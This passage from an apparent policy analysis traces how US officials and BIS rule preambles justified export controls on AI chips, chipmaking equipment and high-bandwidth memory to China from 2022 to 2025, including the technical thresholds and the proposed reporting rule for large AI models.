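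Sullivan mentioned AI as one computing technology among several. He also praised a plan for a national research resource that would give any researcher in the United States access to advanced AI and computing infrastructure. He expressed no reservations about the plan, as he probably would have if he had been worried mainly about what powerful AI might do in anyone's hands.

### The briefing of October 13, 2022

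BIS publicly adopted Sullivan's aim within a month. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) is the text of the agency's public briefing on the new rule, about which people had sent in more than 100 questions. Before answering any, Kendler repeated Sullivan's point about the lead almost word for word and said this was what the new measures "seek to accomplish". No other BIS statement connects the leadership reason to the October rule so directly, and the preamble contains nothing like it.

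She then said AI "clearly illustrates" the government's concerns. She quoted the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, on the advantage that fast and accurate machines offer in any civilian or military field. She then listed hostile uses of AI: military decisions, planning and logistics, electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence, jamming, face recognition for human rights abuses, and disinformation campaigns.

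Most of the military uses Kendler listed come from the preamble, but BIS attributed them there to advanced computing, and Kendler attributed them to AI. Kendler also added disinformation. The preamble discusses nuclear weapons at length, but on that subject Kendler made only the general remark that BIS has long restricted technology useful for weapons of mass destruction. Anyone who heard only the briefing would have thought the rule was mostly about AI.

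Her answers were less clear. One questioner wanted to know how BIS had defined AI, and she replied that the controls depended on the technical parameters of the chip and not on any definition of AI. Others asked why BIS had restricted memory chips as well as logic. Kendler said that all these chips had the most national security applications and could support human rights abuses, but her examples were all about logic. Sullivan had mentioned memory by name when he called for a lead, and his reason explains that part of the rule better than hers does. (The briefing was also looser than the rule. Kendler described the supercomputer limit of 100 petaflops as covering "exascale" machines, a term for computers ten times as fast.)

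### Estevez and Kendler under questioning

Two weeks later, on October 27, Under Secretary Estevez spoke at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he said that the agency's actions were "purely about national security" and that it did not balance trade against security. Estevez, a former weapons buyer, also gave a rival's use of the technology as a reason. He listed the best sensors, the best missile seekers, precision-guided weapons, radar evasion, autonomous vehicles, and AI, which he said China was already using to suppress its own population.

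At CNAS, a Washington Post reporter asked what the point was of restricting the work of US persons. Estevez said that he had the authority, and that letting an American help China make the most advanced chips, or build a supercomputer to use against the United States, "just doesn't seem right to us". He didn't mention nuclear weapons or missiles, although BIS had tied the restriction to nuclear explosions and missiles in the preamble to bring it within the 2018 Act.

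Kendler spoke on November 2 to a BIS advisory committee on information systems. In this second *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), she said that BIS had written the rule for national security and foreign policy reasons, "not economic considerations". She cited China's military-civil fusion policy and said that better computing would help the Chinese army to plan, make decisions and project power abroad. She also warned that advanced computing and AI "in the wrong hands" could lead to wider human rights abuses. This warning follows a sentence about the Chinese government's treatment of its own people, which suggests that she meant abuses by that government rather than misuse of AI in general.

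When asked whether more controls on China were coming, Kendler said she had nothing to announce and referred the committee to Sullivan's September speech, which BIS evidently still regarded as a guide to future policy. She did not repeat the call for the largest possible lead that day.

### "Small yard and high fence"

By the following spring, Sullivan had changed his wording. He gave *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (Sullivan, 2023) at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, on April 27. He said the United States was protecting its basic technologies "with a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few things. He said the chip restrictions were based on "straightforward national security concerns" and would stay "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance". He denied Beijing's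 claim that they amounted to a "technology blockade", and pointed out that trade between the two countries had set a record the year before.

At Brookings, Sullivan justified the controls by how rivals could use the technology and did not mention keeping a lead. The two speeches do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can choose a few technologies and still want to be as far ahead as possible in each. But the test in the Brookings speech is stricter, because a lead in flash memory, for example, would matter only if it could affect the military balance.

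ChatGPT had been available for five months by then, but Sullivan mentioned AI only twice, once as a technology that depends on chips and once in a list of changes to the world economy. This was partly because the speech was about economics.

### Raimondo and the chips redesigned for China

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS, went further than her officials. She spoke on December 2, 2023 at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, to an audience that included chip company executives. BIS had just tightened the 2022 limits to cover the chips Nvidia had made for China, and Nvidia had responded with three more designs, the H20, L20 and L2. Raimondo said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit in a way "that enables them to do AI", "I'm going to control it the very next day". Martin (2023), in *We cannot let China get these chips*, also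 quotes her promise to deny China "our most cutting-edge technology".

Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* adds that Raimondo wanted industry to accept a general goal, "no AI special sauce in your chip", so that engineers would stop designing around each new numerical limit. In the October 2022 preamble, BIS had written only about limiting AI for uses contrary to American interests. Raimondo's goal did not mention uses, which fits the rule better because the rule made no exception for harmless ones.

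Raimondo's words are hard to assign to one of the four reasons. She called China the biggest threat the country had ever faced, which suggests rival use, but denying a competitor the best technology as such is closer to leadership. Her exact phrasing deserves little weight because she was speaking in an onstage conversation, announced as a "fireside chat" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo to Participate in Reagan National Defense Forum* (2023). Less than a month earlier, Kendler had given a more conventional explanation of the same revised rules. In a briefing excerpted in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, she said they responded to the use of American technology in China's military modernization.

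Estevez was the most specific about AI, though only in his last days in office. His remarks are in *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, a transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. It gives the event's date as January 14, 2024, but the year must be 2025, because he says the AI diffusion rule came out the day before. He said that the controls on China since 2022 had all been about "impeding the PRC's ability to build the large-language models" that could threaten the United States and its allies. He said AI improves command, targeting, logistics and autonomous warfare, and that the next generation of models, unlike those already available, would help with cyber warfare and "biological development capabilities".

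That last remark is the closest any of these officials came to giving a misuse reason, because Estevez tied the danger to how capable the model is. But he was explaining why China should not have such models, so this is mainly a rival-use reason. The remark is also poor evidence of the government's reasons in 2022. Estevez told CSIS that the first rule preceded "the explosion of ChatGPT", and the rule's preamble does not mention language models. He may have been describing an old aim in newer terms, or attributing a later aim to the earlier rule.

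Estevez said he had spent a lot of time with chip designers and with people from model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to learn what makes a good AI chip. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned publicly of severe risks from AI, so these conversations could have brought safety concerns to BIS, but Estevez mentioned only the technical advice he received.

### Explaining the gap

Only Sullivan, in his first speech, and Kendler, in her October briefing, called outright for the largest possible lead. In most of the other statements, officials gave hostile uses as the reason, as in the preamble, or spoke of national security in general. The speeches and preambles therefore differ, but less than the September speech alone would suggest. The difference could come from legal drafting, diplomacy or different aims at the White House and BIS.

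Legal drafting explains part of the difference between what officials said and what BIS wrote. The best evidence is Estevez's answer about US persons, in which he defended the restriction without the weapons argument that BIS had needed in writing. But the law explains the preamble's references to nuclear weapons much better than its omission of a technological lead. BIS could have mentioned a lead by citing the Act's paragraph on technological leadership, as it did a year later.

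BIS had acted alone and needed diplomacy to get other governments to follow. Estevez said in October 2022 that no foreign company yet competed with the 11 or so American tools on the new list, but that the Dutch company ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron could develop such tools over time. He expected an agreement with their governments before that happened. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* says there is a legal obstacle, because allied countries' export laws consist almost entirely of lists of items with identifiable uses in weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons. A government with such a law can copy a control on missile technology fairly easily. It would struggle to copy one meant to keep the United States ahead, and might not want to, since its own companies also compete with American ones.

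This explanation fits the change in Sullivan's language. By the time of the Brookings speech, he could say that key allies had followed suit "consistent with their own security concerns", and he no longer talked about a lead. But it does not explain why the October preamble left out the aim of a lead. Kendler announced that aim in a public briefing six days after BIS released the rule, and BIS then posted her text on its website. An agency trying to avoid offending allies is unlikely to have done that.

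BIS probably shared Sullivan's goal of a lead, rather than only wanting to keep American technology away from China's military. Estevez, who had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, sometimes talked as if he had the narrower aim. He told CSIS that China was free to modernize its military, but "they just shouldn't be doing it with our stuff". At the same event, however, he recalled spending a Sunday afternoon on the phone with the Commerce Secretary and Sullivan, the national security adviser, over the details of a single parameter, which suggests that Sullivan was closely involved. Kendler also cited Sullivan as the authority for the rule.

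The same officials probably held both reasons, judging a technology's importance by its hostile uses and considering the US lead when deciding how far to restrict it. Sullivan said in his first speech that leadership in computing was "a national security imperative", so he hardly separated the two himself. The reasons can be distinguished only when an item would help Chinese industry but has no obvious military use. The clearest example is flash memory with 128 layers, which BIS restricted.

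### Allen's reading

Some outside readers thought the rule had a more definite target than officials admitted. Gregory Allen, who directed a project on AI governance at CSIS, argued in October 2022 that the target was Chinese AI. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, he describes a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill" and explains the rule as four restrictions, each of which closes a way around the one before:

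1. China cannot buy the best AI chips, which are American. On its own this would help Chinese chip designers, who would inherit Nvidia's customers.
2. Chinese designers therefore cannot have high-end chips made abroad, because foreign factories depend on American software and equipment.
3. China could still make the chips at home, so the rule cuts off American equipment for advanced factories.
4. China could then try to build its own equipment, so the rule also cuts off American components for that.

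Allen takes his evidence mostly from the design of the rule. He reads the interconnect condition as a way to single out chips for large AI models, since it left China free to buy fast chips for machines such as game consoles. He expected the government to hold the limits constant while technology advanced in the rest of the world, as with the fixed limit in the example above. He also gives a practical reason for applying the controls to all of China. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, but the university kept building leading supercomputers with newer Xeons it obtained through shell companies.

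Kendler's briefing, in which she also put AI first, and Raimondo's later remarks support Allen's reading. It is strongest for the chip limit and weaker for the limits on memory factories. Allen was wrong that the numbers would stay constant, because BIS tightened them a year later. Even if AI was the central target, the danger of AI was not necessarily the motive. In Allen's account, both governments see AI as decisive for military and economic power, which combines the rival-use and leadership reasons. He later told The Wire China that he had chosen his title to describe limits on China's future capacity, not an immediate crushing of Chinese AI.

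### Was the aim to hold back China's economy?

On December 12, 2022, China requested consultations with the United States at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the first step in a formal dispute (DS615). Its commerce ministry called the controls "a typical practice of trade protectionism" and accused Washington of stretching the notion of national security too far, according to the South China Morning Post's *China files WTO suit against US over chip export controls*. A few months later, China still maintained that the curbs were meant to preserve American technological supremacy, according to Space Daily's *China calls for WTO review of US led chip export restrictions*. Sullivan's September speech suggests he would have objected more to the word "supremacy" than to the substance of that claim.

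The legal claims are narrower than the rhetoric. *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, a page from the Office of the US Trade Representative, lists the treaty articles that China invoked. The main ones, in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, require equal treatment of trading partners and prohibit most export restrictions other than duties. China does not have to prove a hidden motive to show that the United States broke either rule.

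Motive would matter mainly for the US legal defense. The same agreement has an exception for essential security interests, which covers, among other things, trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, but it has none for keeping a technological lead. American officials therefore had a reason in trade law, as well as in export law, to talk about the Chinese military.

The US government has so far avoided having to prove its reasons for the controls at the WTO. On February 9, 2023, its ambassador to the WTO wrote to Taiwan's representative, who had asked to join the consultations. She accepted the request but added that, under WTO rules, the dispute system can neither review nor settle questions of national security (Pagán, 2023). The USTR page lists the case as pending and records nothing after that letter and a similar one to Russia. The two sides have given opposing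 accounts of what the controls are for, and the WTO has not ruled on either.

Analysts in Washington raised the same issue without accusing anyone of protectionism. At the CNAS event, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Estevez that the rule would foreseeably damage China's economy on a large scale, perhaps more than its military, and asked whether BIS had weighed this. Estevez answered that the economic damage could be a consideration but that national security would override it. He added that the rule affected only the high end of the chip business and that China could keep making chips for car airbags. Earlier that morning, he had denied that the controls were about the "economic destruction of China".

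That denial is partly credible. BIS left China's production of older chips largely alone, and even Allen thought that the United States was not trying to push China into a recession. But the critics have a stronger case that the controls were meant to hold back China's most advanced industries. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* describes the rule's objective as limiting China's development in microelectronics for the foreseeable future. Estevez said much the same at CNAS, describing the controls on equipment and parts as "precluding them from advancing to the most advanced levels". The controls also affected factories that were already running. SMIC, China's leading manufacturer of logic chips, had a 14-nanometer production line by then, and Allen concluded that the government wanted to put it out of business.

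Officials replied that national security required controls that damage Chinese industry, because China's civilian and military industries are so closely connected. If they are right, the damage is a deliberate means to a military end. Officials asserted this connection, known as military-civil fusion, far more often than they gave evidence for it.

### Accidents and loss of control

Sullivan did not mention AI accidents, or AI systems acting against their developers or users, in his two speeches. Neither did Kendler when explaining the rule in October and November 2022, or Estevez in his opening remarks at CNAS and CSIS. Press reports of Raimondo's appearance do not quote her on either subject. Officials gave many other speeches about export controls in these years, so one of them may have raised these subjects elsewhere.

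This silence means little in the autumn of 2022, for the same reason as in the preamble. It is more informative by December 2023, because Raimondo had announced a US AI Safety Institute inside her own department only a month before the Reagan forum. She clearly knew the arguments about dangerous AI, and she still presented the chip controls as a way of keeping AI from China. Estevez's later remark about biology and future models concerns what a hostile government could do with a model that works as its developers intended.

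## Chip, equipment and memory rules from October 2023 to January 2025

### The new wording of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released two rules on October 17, 2023, one on chips and supercomputers and one on chipmaking equipment. In the preamble to the chip rule, BIS gave AI a much larger role than it had a year earlier. It called "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" particularly problematic, saying they can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. Developers train foundation models on very broad data and can then adapt them to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind.

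Most of the reasons from 2022 have a counterpart in the new preamble:

- Military decisions: BIS listed the same benefits as in 2022 but attributed them to AI models instead of advanced computing.
- Weapons design: in 2022 computers improved the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. In 2023 AI models improve the design of weapons, and nuclear weapons come up mainly where BIS summarizes the earlier rule.
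- Battlefield systems: the 2022 list was electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. The 2023 list is about what frontier AI models might do, and includes unmanned combat systems, target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks.
- China's ambitions: in 2022 BIS cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2023 it cited a US intelligence assessment from that February for China's goal of surpassing the American and allied militaries.
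- Surveillance: this was a main concern in 2022 and gets only a brief mention in the 2023 introduction. But BIS now offered some evidence. In reply to a comment, it pointed to its 2019 decision to put the Xinjiang region's Public Security Bureau and 18 local bureaus on the Entity List.

The 2023 argument was also more of a forecast than the 2022 one. In 2022 BIS wrote that China was already using advanced computing in these ways. In 2023 it wrote mostly about what AI models "can" do and what their use "would" achieve, and it gave no example of the Chinese military using a foundation model.

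BIS did not draft the preamble very carefully, so single words in it are not strong evidence of what the agency meant. One sentence describes the restricted chips as critical for "preventing or limiting" the development of weapons of mass destruction, which must be the opposite of what BIS intended.

The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, told its clients that the policy reason was the same as in 2022: China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. Wiley was right in terms of the four kinds of reason, because BIS still gave a rival-use reason, though its main concern was now the rival's use of AI.

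One commenter challenged that reason, arguing that Chinese military systems mostly run on older chips made in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that this may be true of some weapons, but replied that advanced chips are critical for the most advanced ones, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help design them. The reply did not explain why the Chinese army would need chips for training large AI models.

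### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Between the two preambles, OpenAI released ChatGPT and, in March 2023, the much more capable GPT-4. BIS does not mention either of them in its reasons, though they may explain the new wording.

They probably do explain the vocabulary, since "frontier" and "foundation model" do not appear in BIS's reasons for the 2022 rule but were common terms in Washington by the autumn of 2023. A closer source was the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, less than two weeks after BIS released its rules. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyber attacks, or evade human control through deception. The first of these is a misuse reason and the last is a loss-of-control reason. BIS used almost the same term without the definition and tied it to the Chinese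 military instead. BIS very likely knew of the order while the White House was drafting it, and so had safety reasons available but left them out of the preamble.

The new products explain less about the purpose of the controls. Kendler had already attributed the military uses to AI in her briefing, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out, and the interconnect condition in the first rule already suited chips for training large models. BIS also had a simpler motive for acting in 2023, which did not depend on public interest in chatbots. It wrote that it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the ones it had restricted, which fits the A800.

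### The closest BIS came to a misuse reason

In the 2023 preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security never clearly gives misuse as a reason for the controls. It comes closest when it agrees with a comment about AI in the wrong hands and in two questions it asks the public at the end.

In the first, BIS asked what further rules might be needed for cloud companies whose customers rent computing power to develop large dual-use models. It suggested that officials might identify such models by their number of parameters (weights), the computing power used in training or the amount of training data. BIS tied its concern in this question to the model's size and ability and did not mention China. Elsewhere in the preamble, however, it said it worried about cloud services because China could use them to get around the chip controls. In context this is mainly a rival-use reason, though someone worried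 about misuse could also have endorsed BIS's wording.

In the second question, BIS asked for technical ways to stop chips from being combined in very large numbers, and offered to exempt chips with such safeguards from the controls. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely with each other, but whose connection to anything outside was limited to 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction.

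The corrections for a model with 10 billion weights come to 20 gigabytes. If many of these products trained such a model together, then by the earlier formula for passing corrections around a ring, each would have to send nearly 40 gigabytes after every step, which would take about 40 seconds. Eight A100s do the same exchange in about a tenth of a second. A buyer could still train a small or medium model on one product but would gain little by adding more.

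This proposal is better evidence of BIS's motives than most of the stated reasons. BIS was willing to let China buy fast AI chips without a license if nobody could use them to train the largest models. An official who wanted the United States to lead in every kind of AI would have had little reason to offer that. It wouldn't have satisfied an official worried about Chinese drones recognizing targets either, since a medium-sized model may be enough for that. The offer fits best with a belief that the largest models pose a distinct danger, a view AI safety researchers tend to share. But the limit would have applied only to chips that otherwise needed a license, so an American company could still have bought ordinary chips and trained any model it liked.

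### From interconnect speed to performance density

The new chip limits dropped the interconnect condition, which Nvidia had avoided meeting by slowing the A800's connections. The A800 now needed a license because of its computing speed alone. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the condition, but the thresholds in the same document omit it.

Without the condition, companies could have tried another way around the rule by making smaller chips and selling more of them. BIS therefore added a second measure:

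performance density = TPP / die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits, and only dies made with modern non-planar transistors count. The Bureau of Industry and Security set two levels of control:

- A license, if TPP is at least 4,800, or if TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92.
- Advance notice for sales to China, if TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and density at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or if TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 3.2 but below 5.92. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to object.

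Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. Exporters can use the notice procedure for those above that threshold, including the fastest gaming cards.

If a company cut an A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800. But each would also have half the area, so its density would stay at about 6.0 and it would still need a license. A quarter of an A100, with a TPP of 1,248, would not need one. BIS presumably accepted this because connecting four times as many chips is expensive and slow.

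### The chips that still passed

The H20, L20 and L2, the redesigned chips that prompted Raimondo's warning, all passed. The figures below come from the chips' published specifications, except those for the half chip, which is hypothetical.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | License |
| Half an A100 | 2,496 | 413 | 6.0 | License |
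| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Free |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Free |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Free |

The H20, L20 and L2 each fall just below a different threshold. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. The other condition for notice applies from a TPP of 1,600, but only if density is at least 3.2, and the H20's density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9. The L20 also avoids this condition because its density is below 3.2, and the L2 avoids it because its TPP is below 1,600. The three chips were free only of the chip limits. The rules on military buyers, listed companies and supercomputers still applied, and BIS began to require licenses for the H20 in 2025.

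For training, the H20, which Nvidia could sell freely, is a poor substitute for the H100, which BIS had banned. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and matching that takes nearly seven H20s. But the H20 is faster at running a finished model for a single user. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100 about 3,350. With a model of 70 billion weights at one byte each, the limit is 4,000 / 70, or about 57 words or parts of words a second, on the H20 and about 48 on the H100.

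### Which reason the limits fit

Of the reasons BIS gave, concern about the training of large AI models best fits the limits. BIS said the notice procedure was meant to cover chips that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large-scale systems. It also asked the public to help narrow the limits to chips that raise this concern.

The chip limits fit the military uses less well. BIS wrote about both developing and deploying AI models, but a headquarters that uses a model to plan operations needs chips to run it, and the H20 runs models very well. Mass surveillance also requires chips for running models. If these uses had been the main target, BIS would have had good reason to limit memory speed as well.

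The chip limits are least suited to restricting weapons simulation. TPP gives no extra weight, beyond the bit length, to speed at the 64-bit precision that simulation needs. A hypothetical chip built mainly for 64-bit work could perform 37 trillion such operations a second, nearly twice as many as the A100, and still have the same TPP as the H20 (37 × 64 = 2,368). If its die were large enough, it would need neither a license nor notice. BIS left simulation to the supercomputer control, which would still cover a Chinese machine with about 2,700 of these chips. BIS also asked whether its definition of a supercomputer was starting to cover ordinary commercial data centers, which suggests that it wanted to keep the purposes of the two controls separate.

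In its paperwork estimates, BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year from the new procedure but only 200 more license applications. It also said that companies had filed fewer than the 1,700 applications it had predicted for the first year. Most of the trade BIS expected to review under the 2023 changes was in the less powerful chips and in gaming cards.

The rule also covered more places than the first one. Exporters now needed a license to send the most powerful chips to several dozen countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would usually approve licenses for buyers there. They also needed one to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere, even in London. BIS explained that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad to train models. In this account, as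 in 2022, the danger depends on who owns the chips.

BIS applied the same reasoning to Chinese chip designers. In the same week, it added Biren, which designs AI chips, and several related companies to the Entity List. Its notice states that advanced chips can supply AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

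### The equipment rule and the April 2024 clarifications

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed its new controls under regional stability without explaining how a chip could destabilize a region. It gave an explanation in the second October 2023 rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. BIS (2023) wrote that advanced weapons and military AI would help adversaries surpass the United States and its allies, "destabilizing regional and global security status quos". On this theory, a region is stable as long as the United States and its allies are stronger. That brings concern about how rivals would use chips very close to the aim of preserving US leadership, although the lead in question is military.

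In the equipment rule's preamble, BIS also explained why it restricted memory, which Kendler had struggled to do at her briefing. BIS said future weapons will need memory to store large amounts of data at high speed. That is a military use, but BIS did not explain why a weapon would need the 128-layer flash memory found in phones.

At the same time, BIS moved the restricted equipment into the national security category for China and other arms-embargoed countries "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption", before the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed to such controls. BIS could therefore use the national security category for controls that no other country had accepted, although regional stability was a convenient category for them. BIS also extended its controls to more foreign-made machines. A foreign-made product is usually not subject to the EAR if American parts make up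 only a small share of its value. For one type of lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, BIS set the allowed share at zero.

The weapons argument for restricting US persons became somewhat weaker. A commenter objected that no ally had told its citizens that helping with advanced chip production in China could in itself support weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not dispute this and exempted many Americans who work for companies from the United States and close allies. In the chip rule, BIS acknowledged that the restricted activities may in some cases be unrelated to such weapons, but it saw a "significant possibility" of a connection. Anyone who disagreed could say so in a license application. BIS's acknowledgment supports the view that it relied on the weapons argument partly because it needed the legal authority.

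On April 4, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that corrected errors in the two October 2023 rules and clarified them. It made clear, for example, that exporters must give advance notice for computers if the chips inside require it, and that they need a license for parts that will end up in Chinese-made chipmaking equipment.

In its announcement, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave reasons that read more like those of 2022. It repeated its earlier list of military uses and the surveillance of citizens, this time as uses of "advanced" AI applications. It did not mention foundation models or frontier AI. This was a press release about technical corrections, so BIS may have reused familiar text. Still, if GPT-4's arrival had fundamentally changed how BIS justified the controls,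 the announcement would probably show some trace of it.

### High-bandwidth memory

The H20's advantage in running models comes from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies, connecting them with thousands of vertical wires and placing the stack beside the processor. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data connections, each carrying up to 6.4 billion bits a second, so it delivers 1,024 × 6.4 / 8, or about 819 gigabytes a second. An ordinary graphics memory chip with 32 connections at 16 billion bits a second delivers 64 gigabytes a second. Without HBM, an AI processor would spend much of its time waiting for data, however fast it could calculate.

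In rules released on December 2, 2024, BIS restricted HBM separately for the first time. It again divided speed by area, setting the limit at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the memory package. An HBM3 stack reaches about 7, and the older generations then on sale also exceeded the limit.

BIS did not apply this limit to HBM that a manufacturer had already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 to China with its memory attached, while a Chinese company could not buy the same memory for its own processors. This exemption makes more sense if BIS aimed to keep Chinese companies from building their own AI chips than if it mainly worried about what Chinese users could do with fast memory. The limit could hold back Chinese chipmakers because three companies (SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States) made nearly all the world's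 HBM.

The other December measures had the same aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and added about 140 parties to the Entity List, many of them Chinese equipment makers. It also created new foreign direct product rules for equipment made outside the United States, but exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published the following month, describes the new product rules as intended to "impair the capability" of certain countries and companies to produce advanced chips. When BIS announced the December rules, it said they were meant to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to hold back an independent Chinese chip industry.

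BIS had raised the second aim before. In October 2022 it wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would be contrary to American interests, and a year later it described its chip and equipment limits as covering "key gateway items" that China needed but could not make. In those preambles, BIS treated this concern as secondary to what China might do with the chips, but by December 2024 it had become an aim of its own. This was a predictable result of the earlier rules, because once BIS had stopped most sales of the best chips, China's main legal way to get them was to make them.

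This change of emphasis brought BIS closer to the leadership reason and to what China had alleged at the WTO. BIS's position still differed from both because it connected Chinese chip production to future weapons and military AI. But a rule that puts production before weapons is harder to distinguish from industrial policy than one that starts with weapons.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

The next rule dealt with a loophole in contract manufacturing. A foundry such as TSMC makes chips that other companies design. It may not know how fast a finished chip will be, because the customer may keep the design file confidential, and the speed can be hard to work out even with the file.

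In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. In the January 2025 rule, BIS said this warning was inadequate because some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the limits, and because a customer can order dies just below 50 billion transistors and have another company combine them in a larger package. Two dies with 45 billion transistors each, for example, would give the customer 90 billion, more than the H100's 80 billion.

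BIS wrote that this risk "is not hypothetical" and that Chinese companies had persistently used intermediaries and shell companies to evade the controls. BIS did not name a case, but Reuters had reported in October 2024 that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor.

The rule, published on January 16, 2025, requires a foundry to treat the advanced logic chips it makes for others as if they exceeded the AI chip limits, so it needs a license to send them anywhere. The foundry does not have to do this if BIS has approved or otherwise authorized the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS chose transistor counts and manufacturing processes because companies can check them without relying on the customer's word.

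The reasons specific to this rule are therefore compliance and diversion, which explain how BIS wanted to enforce the chip limits but not why it had them. To justify the limits themselves, BIS reused its October 2023 wording with small changes. It added "autonomous weapons" to the list of things large foundation models could improve and dropped the phrase about capabilities of concern. BIS also quoted the February 2023 intelligence assessment again, on how China's AI and data analysis could expand beyond domestic use. In 2023 it had cited this among its military concerns. Now it added that China could export its surveillance technology and use it to repress people abroad.

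At the start of the preamble, BIS wrote that the controls since October 2022 were meant to keep critical technology from "malicious state and non-state actors in the PRC and elsewhere". This is poor evidence that preventing misuse was a reason for the controls in October 2022, because the preamble from that month does not discuss non-state actors at all. The phrase may also refer to shell companies that buy chips for someone else, the obvious non-state actors in a rule about diversion, rather than to terrorists or criminals with AI models. BIS's rule on AI model weights, filed only three days earlier, may also have influenced the wording.

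The table compares the five rules.

| Rule | Stated uses and reasons | How BIS describes AI | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, chips | Weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons, military decisions, cyber attacks, surveillance | Large "frontier" or "dual-use" models that could strengthen China's military | Chips by TPP and density, in more countries and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere |
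| October 2023, equipment | Similar military uses, human rights, regional and global stability | A military capability that depends on advanced chips | More kinds of chipmaking equipment, including some foreign lithography machines |
| April 2024, clarifications | Advanced weapons, military decisions, electronic warfare, surveillance | "Applications" that run on advanced chips | Computers containing chips that need notice; parts for Chinese-made equipment |
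| December 2024, memory and equipment | Chinese production of advanced chips; military AI | A technology that could change warfare and needs advanced chips and memory | HBM sold separately, more equipment, about 140 listed parties |
| January 2025, foundries | Compliance and diversion; weapons, military decisions, repression abroad | Large foundation models, now also linked to autonomous weapons | Advanced logic chips from foundries, unless someone BIS trusts vouches for them |

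## Rules aimed at AI models themselves, September 2024 to January 2025

BIS discussed AI models in the chip rules only to explain why it was restricting hardware. In September 2024 it proposed requiring American companies to report on the models themselves, and in January 2025 it restricted exports of some models' weights. Both documents come much closer to the concerns of AI safety than the chip rules do.

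### The reporting proposal

BIS published the proposal in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It was a reporting requirement, not an export control. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS was carrying out Section 4.2 of President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models" and from owners of large computing clusters.

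A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros)
- acquiring a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second, with connections faster than 300 gigabits a second between its machines

BIS would then have sent the company questions about its training plans, its protection of the weights and the results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm. The company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

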